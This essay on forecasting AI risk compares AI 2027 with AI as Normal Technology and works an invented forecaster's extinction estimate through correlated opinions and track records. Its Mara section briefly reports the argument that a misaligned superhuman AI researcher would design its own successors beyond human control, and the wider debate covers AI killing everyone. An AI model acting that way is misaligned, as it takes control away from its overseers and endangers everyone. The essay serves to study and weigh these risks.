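The sceptical and concerned forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks disagreed mostly about how the world changes. Two widely read forecasts from April 2025 differ on the same question. *AI 2027* is a story in which AI overtakes people within two years. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Anyone who wants to estimate the effects of AGI without assuming disaster or paradise has to take a position on how the world changes.

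### Two forecasts and their premises

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project in California, led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, AI agents become better than people at nearly every task, and the United States and China enter an arms race, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). The scenario's key premise is that AI will learn to do AI research. Each generation of models would then help build the next, and progress would accelerate sharply.

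In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, by which they mean one that can be as important as electricity or the internet. They object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". Their key premise is that better AI will change things slowly, because companies must first reorganise their work and people must learn when to trust it. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says both the benefits and the harms will take decades to arrive.

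The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. Three of these are that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI well enough without solving alignment (getting it to act as they intend).

The two sides later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with other AIs at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if strong AGI came into use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Their main dispute is about whether and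 when strong AGI will come into use.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How would strong AGI arise? | From current methods, with a sharp acceleration once AI automates AI research | Through slow learning from the real world, not in a lab alone |
| When? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, as of November 2025 | Not soon, and beyond the period anyone can usefully plan for |
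| When will AI book a flight as reliably as a travel agent? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| Is alignment essential? | Yes for strong AGI, because other controls would fail | It helps, but other controls can do much of the work |

The two sides agreed on policy more than one might expect. Both wanted independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also thought AI companies should not be able to hide a rapid jump in capabilities from the public.

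### Where each side stood in November 2026

In the joint article, both sides said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side said it only barely agreed. The two sides continued to agree on this for about a year.

Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved both later and earlier. His median for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and 2030 by the time of the joint article. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported faster progress than they had expected in AI that writes software. Kokotajlo now expected that by mid-2028 an AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than lose its coding AI, more than a year earlier than he had previously forecast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates.

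METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed these forecasts a lot. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

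Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They revised their published forecast when the evidence went against it, as forecasters should. But both METR estimates behind the 1.7 were very uncertain. They also tried several other methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extend recent trends using METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so their results don't confirm each other independently.

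On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation based on nearly the opposite forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously enough to test for it. But they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups for opposite mistakes. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, assume that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle. Defenders of existing institutions recognise the obstacles but treat them as permanent. For example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster. If a new drug needs four years of design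 and eight of testing, instant design would cut the wait from 12 years to eight, and only faster testing could cut it further. A forecast of AGI's benefits therefore has to include a forecast of how institutions will respond.

The two teams also rely on different evidence about AI research. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress. Kapoor and colleagues gave frontier AI agents open-ended research tasks, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Both findings can be correct, since AI could speed up a lab a great deal by doing work whose results are easy to check, while people still do the open-ended research. The teams still disagree about whether skill at easily checked tasks will soon carry over to open-ended ones. If it does, a lab could automate its research by the end of 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded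 that this would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. If every company still needed its researchers by then, Lifland and colleagues would have missed a prediction they made very publicly.

### Inevitability as an assumption

People who argue about when AGI will arrive often take for granted that it will. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, use the history of technological predictions to question that assumption. The American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

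The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks progress as a whole may be one large S-curve. An S-curve looks almost the same as accelerating growth until it begins to level off, so it is hard to tell from past data who is right. Modis's own method has also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

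Fisher and Severini say that anyone who thinks AGI is coming must believe that machines can be intelligent in a way we could recognise, that long-run patterns from the past will continue, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. Someone who gave these claims probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier ones were true, should be only about 50% sure that all three are true.

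The third claim is stronger than it needs to be, because steady progress could also produce AGI, only later. But the calculation does show that combining only a few fairly confident beliefs can lead to an uncertain conclusion.

Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help bring it about. A company that is sure someone will build AGI has a strong reason to try to build it first, and its rivals then have more reason to hurry. An estimate of when AGI will arrive is therefore partly an estimate of what people will choose to do. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. Their date is a forecast only for that case, and quoting it without the condition misrepresents it.

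Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical choice too. Comparing AI to electricity, as the "normal" view does, assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, which the other side disputes.

### Working through "a 10% chance"

Mara, a forecaster invented for this example along with her numbers, wants to decide whether she agrees that there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. That is slightly below the figure Hubinger gave in public.

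Mara begins by defining the event and the date. "Everyone" could mean every person on Earth, or enough people that civilisation never recovers. "AI kills" might include deaths from a virus that a terrorist used AI to design. She decides to count only literal extinction by the end of 2036, with AI as a main cause, whether or not a person directed it.

The wording of a question can decide whether a forecast turns out right. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

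The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would mean a 54% chance by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean only about a 1.4% chance within ten years. The risk probably won't be constant, but two people who both say "10%" can still disagree widely about the risk if they mean different periods.

Next, Mara separates the chance of AGI from what would happen if it arrived. For this she needs one definition of AGI, which is difficult to settle on even in professional surveys. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A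 footnote describes AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. AI that meets the first definition could arrive years before AI that meets the second. Mara chooses the first and estimates a 50% chance that AI will meet it by the end of 2036.

She then lists good, mixed and bad outcomes, much as AI Impacts did in its survey, and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, assuming AGI arrives in time.

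| State of the world at the end of 2036 | Chance if AGI arrives | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very good: disease and poverty fall sharply, and people stay in control | 25% | 12.5% |
| Good: large gains, with job losses that governments manage | 30% | 15% |
| Mixed: gains and harms roughly balance | 15% | 7.5% |
| Bad: AI-backed dictatorships, or a disaster that kills millions | 20% | 10% |
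| Worst: AI kills everyone | 10% | 5% |
| AGI has not arrived | – | 50% |

AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, so each outcome's overall chance is half its chance given AGI. For the worst outcome, that is 0.5 × 10%, or 5%. Strictly, Mara should also count the chance that a weaker AI kills everyone if AGI doesn't arrive. If she put that at 0.2%, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the total.

Before trusting these numbers, she writes the strongest argument for expecting each outcome, in words that people who expect it would accept. For the worst outcome, she could use Lifland and colleagues' argument that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that a misaligned one would design its own successors. For the bad outcome, she could use the reasoning of experts who think AI will strengthen surveillance and censorship. The median expert in the June survey gave roughly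 a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. For the good outcomes, she could use Kapoor and colleagues' argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to prepare. For the mixed outcome, she might imagine cheaper medicine alongside wages that never recover.

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, so writing these cases could lead Mara to overestimate their chances. If a scenario has five details and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance. She should therefore judge each row of the table as a whole, including ways it could happen that she hasn't thought of.

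She also names observations that would change her estimate, the cruxes that the eight-week debate tried to find. One could be that by the end of 2027, AI agents write open-ended research papers that expert reviewers accept. Suppose she thinks this has an 80% chance if AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 40% chance if it won't. Her probability of AGI by 2036 should then rise from 50% to 67% if such papers are accepted in time, and fall to 25% if they aren't. If her estimate of the chance of extinction given AGI stays the same, her overall estimate for extinction would become 6.7% or 2.5%.

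A forecaster who writes down her first estimate before hearing anyone else's can later see how much other people influenced her. The Delphi method builds on this idea. Experts give their views anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have used it to forecast AI. Anonymity makes it harder for people to follow the most eminent expert, though they may still move towards the group's answers.

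### One view, two percentages

Mara's table of estimates can support three different accounts of her views. She can truthfully tell one journalist that AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and another that there is a 5% chance that everyone dies from AI by the end of 2036. A third could call her an optimist, because she thinks a good or very good outcome has a 55% chance if AGI arrives.

She therefore disagrees with the original claim of a 10% chance of extinction overall. To reach that figure, she would have to be certain that AGI will arrive, or give extinction a 20% chance if it does. She could discuss the first estimate with Lifland and colleagues, and the second with people who study alignment or how governments respond to emergencies.

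In the June survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute similarly separated the pace of AI progress from the risk at each pace. It asked experts about the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI that matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Using these medians, someone who gave slow progress a 60% chance and rapid progress 40%, ignoring anything in between, would estimate the overall chance at about 5%.

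The fivefold difference doesn't prove that speeding up AI would multiply the danger by five. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world where countries are already racing, and the race could be dangerous in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, which show only what tends to accompany an event, when people usually want to know what it would cause.

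### Counting opinions that depend on each other

Suppose Mara now asks ten colleagues at one lab, and they all give answers near 10%. How much this should change her own estimate depends on how far their mistakes have a common source, such as the same books, lunchtime arguments and test results.

Treat each person's estimate as the best possible estimate plus an error. The errors average zero, and each has the same variance, *σ*², which measures how widely they scatter. If the errors are unrelated, the average of *n* estimates has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger:

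*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Dividing *σ*² by this gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For ten colleagues with a correlation *r* of 0.6, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. Twenty colleagues would still count as about 1.6, and a thousand as fewer than 1.7, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*.

One outsider would help much more. If the outsider is as reliable as each colleague but shares none of their errors, Mara could give the colleagues' average 61% of the weight and the outsider 39%, and the result would be worth about 2.6 independent estimates. A simple average of all 11 answers would be worth only about 1.9, because the outsider would get one-eleventh of the weight.

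The formula assumes that everyone is equally reliable and counts equally in the average, that *r* is the average correlation between pairs, and that the errors average zero. If the lab's culture makes all ten overestimate the risk by the same amount, averaging doesn't remove that bias, however many people she asks.

The correlation *r* is also between people's errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they are right, so their agreement is no reason to discount them. Nobody can measure the errors in estimates of extinction, so Mara has to guess *r* or borrow a value from questions with known answers. If *r* is 0.3, the ten colleagues would count as 2.7 independent people, and if it is 0.8, they would count as 1.2, so it is safest to treat them as between one and three.

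In practice, forecasters are often not equally reliable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could be due to chance. A team of all 274 programs finished about 12 points behind. Adding weaker forecasters made the average much worse, which can't happen under the formula.

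### Scoring communities on past forecasts

A better way to choose whom to trust is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out. One common score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event that happened as 1, so lower scores are better. If an event happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. A fair comparison needs rival communities to answer the same large set of questions in advance.

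The 2022 existential risk tournament offers such a test. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
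| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better each time. Someone who had trusted the groups equally and looked only at the olympiad should now favour the experts on AI progress by about 79 to 21. All four results largely reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected. They are therefore not independent, and multiplying their ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, would overstate the evidence.

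Across all the subjects, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. A group scored only on AI may therefore do well because it expects rapid change rather than because it is skilled at forecasting.

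Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, so pooling helps when people make different mistakes. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relationship with people's estimates of extinction risk, so it doesn't show which side is right about that risk.

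Forecasters can also score their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure that later data raised to about 75%. Publishing a disappointing result was good practice, but the grade depended on their choices, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% from the start.

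Narayanan and Kapoor's long-range forecast is harder to grade. In the joint article, they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. A decade of very fast progress could disprove this, but it can't be confirmed before 2075. Their claims about specific obstacles, such as how well AI agents do open-ended research, are much easier to check.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel predicted twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because LEAP asked the same people both times, the rise can't come from worried or excited newcomers joining the panel.

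The median expert in the spring survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, well below Mara's 50% by the end of 2036 and far below the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive could by itself explain much of the difference between communities' estimates of overall extinction risk. However, the panel answered months before METR's report, and its members may have changed their forecasts since.

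The experts already seem to have been too cautious. In April and May, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of just over three hours at that reliability. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. If the length kept doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, it would go from three hours to eight in less than six months.

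In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers say they hope to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. This approach will be more useful if skill on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones, such as what would happen if AGI arrived. It may not, since Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

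### Guesses and biased lists

Big Technology calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage only makes guesswork look mathematical. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar objection in a July 2024 essay, which they summarise in *At a glance* as saying that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy.

They are right that Mara is guessing. If the chance of AGI could reasonably be from 30% to 70%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives from 3% to 20%, her overall figure could be from about 1% to 14%. She should report that range along with the 5%, and should not pretend that the calculation has made her guesses more accurate.

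For some decisions, this uncertainty hardly matters. Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers seem worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 14%, which may be why both sides of the scenario dispute support them. The uncertainty matters more for a long ban on training new models, which would cost a great deal and is much easier to justify at 14% than at 1%. The objection is strongest for a decision like this, and Mara's 5% should not settle it. But a minister who rejects a ban because extinction is "too speculative" is also guessing that the risk is low enough to accept. If the minister writes that guess down, other people can at least challenge it.

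An even-handed list of outcomes can introduce a different bias. People who have no firm opinion tend to spread their probability across whatever options they see, so their estimate for any one outcome depends partly on how many are listed. Someone who knew nothing might give each of Mara's five outcomes 20%, which would put extinction at 10% overall. If she had divided the same futures into ten outcomes, with extinction still one of them, the same person would give it 10%, or 5% overall.

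Listing two good outcomes opposite two bad ones also suggests that good and bad are about equally likely, and can make a row called "mixed" seem like the sensible choice. Kapoor and colleagues' chart has a similar problem, because they chose its two axes and their own organisation sits in the corner for those who take everything seriously. Choosing the middle can involve as much of an assumption as choosing either extreme. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Averaging two forecasts shows one reason. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2070, the midpoint is 2049, which neither may think likely. Someone unsure which forecaster is right should give some probability to each date.

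Mara can check how much her list of outcomes has influenced her estimates. She could first estimate only the probability that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036, then fill in the table a week later. She could also split the good outcomes into four categories and see whether her probability of extinction falls. LEAP's organisers asked about catastrophic risks in one survey and planned to ask about benefits in the next. Reversing that order for half the panel would show whether the order affects the answers. If Mara gets 12% from the direct question and 5% from the table, she should report both and work out which of her assumptions changed.
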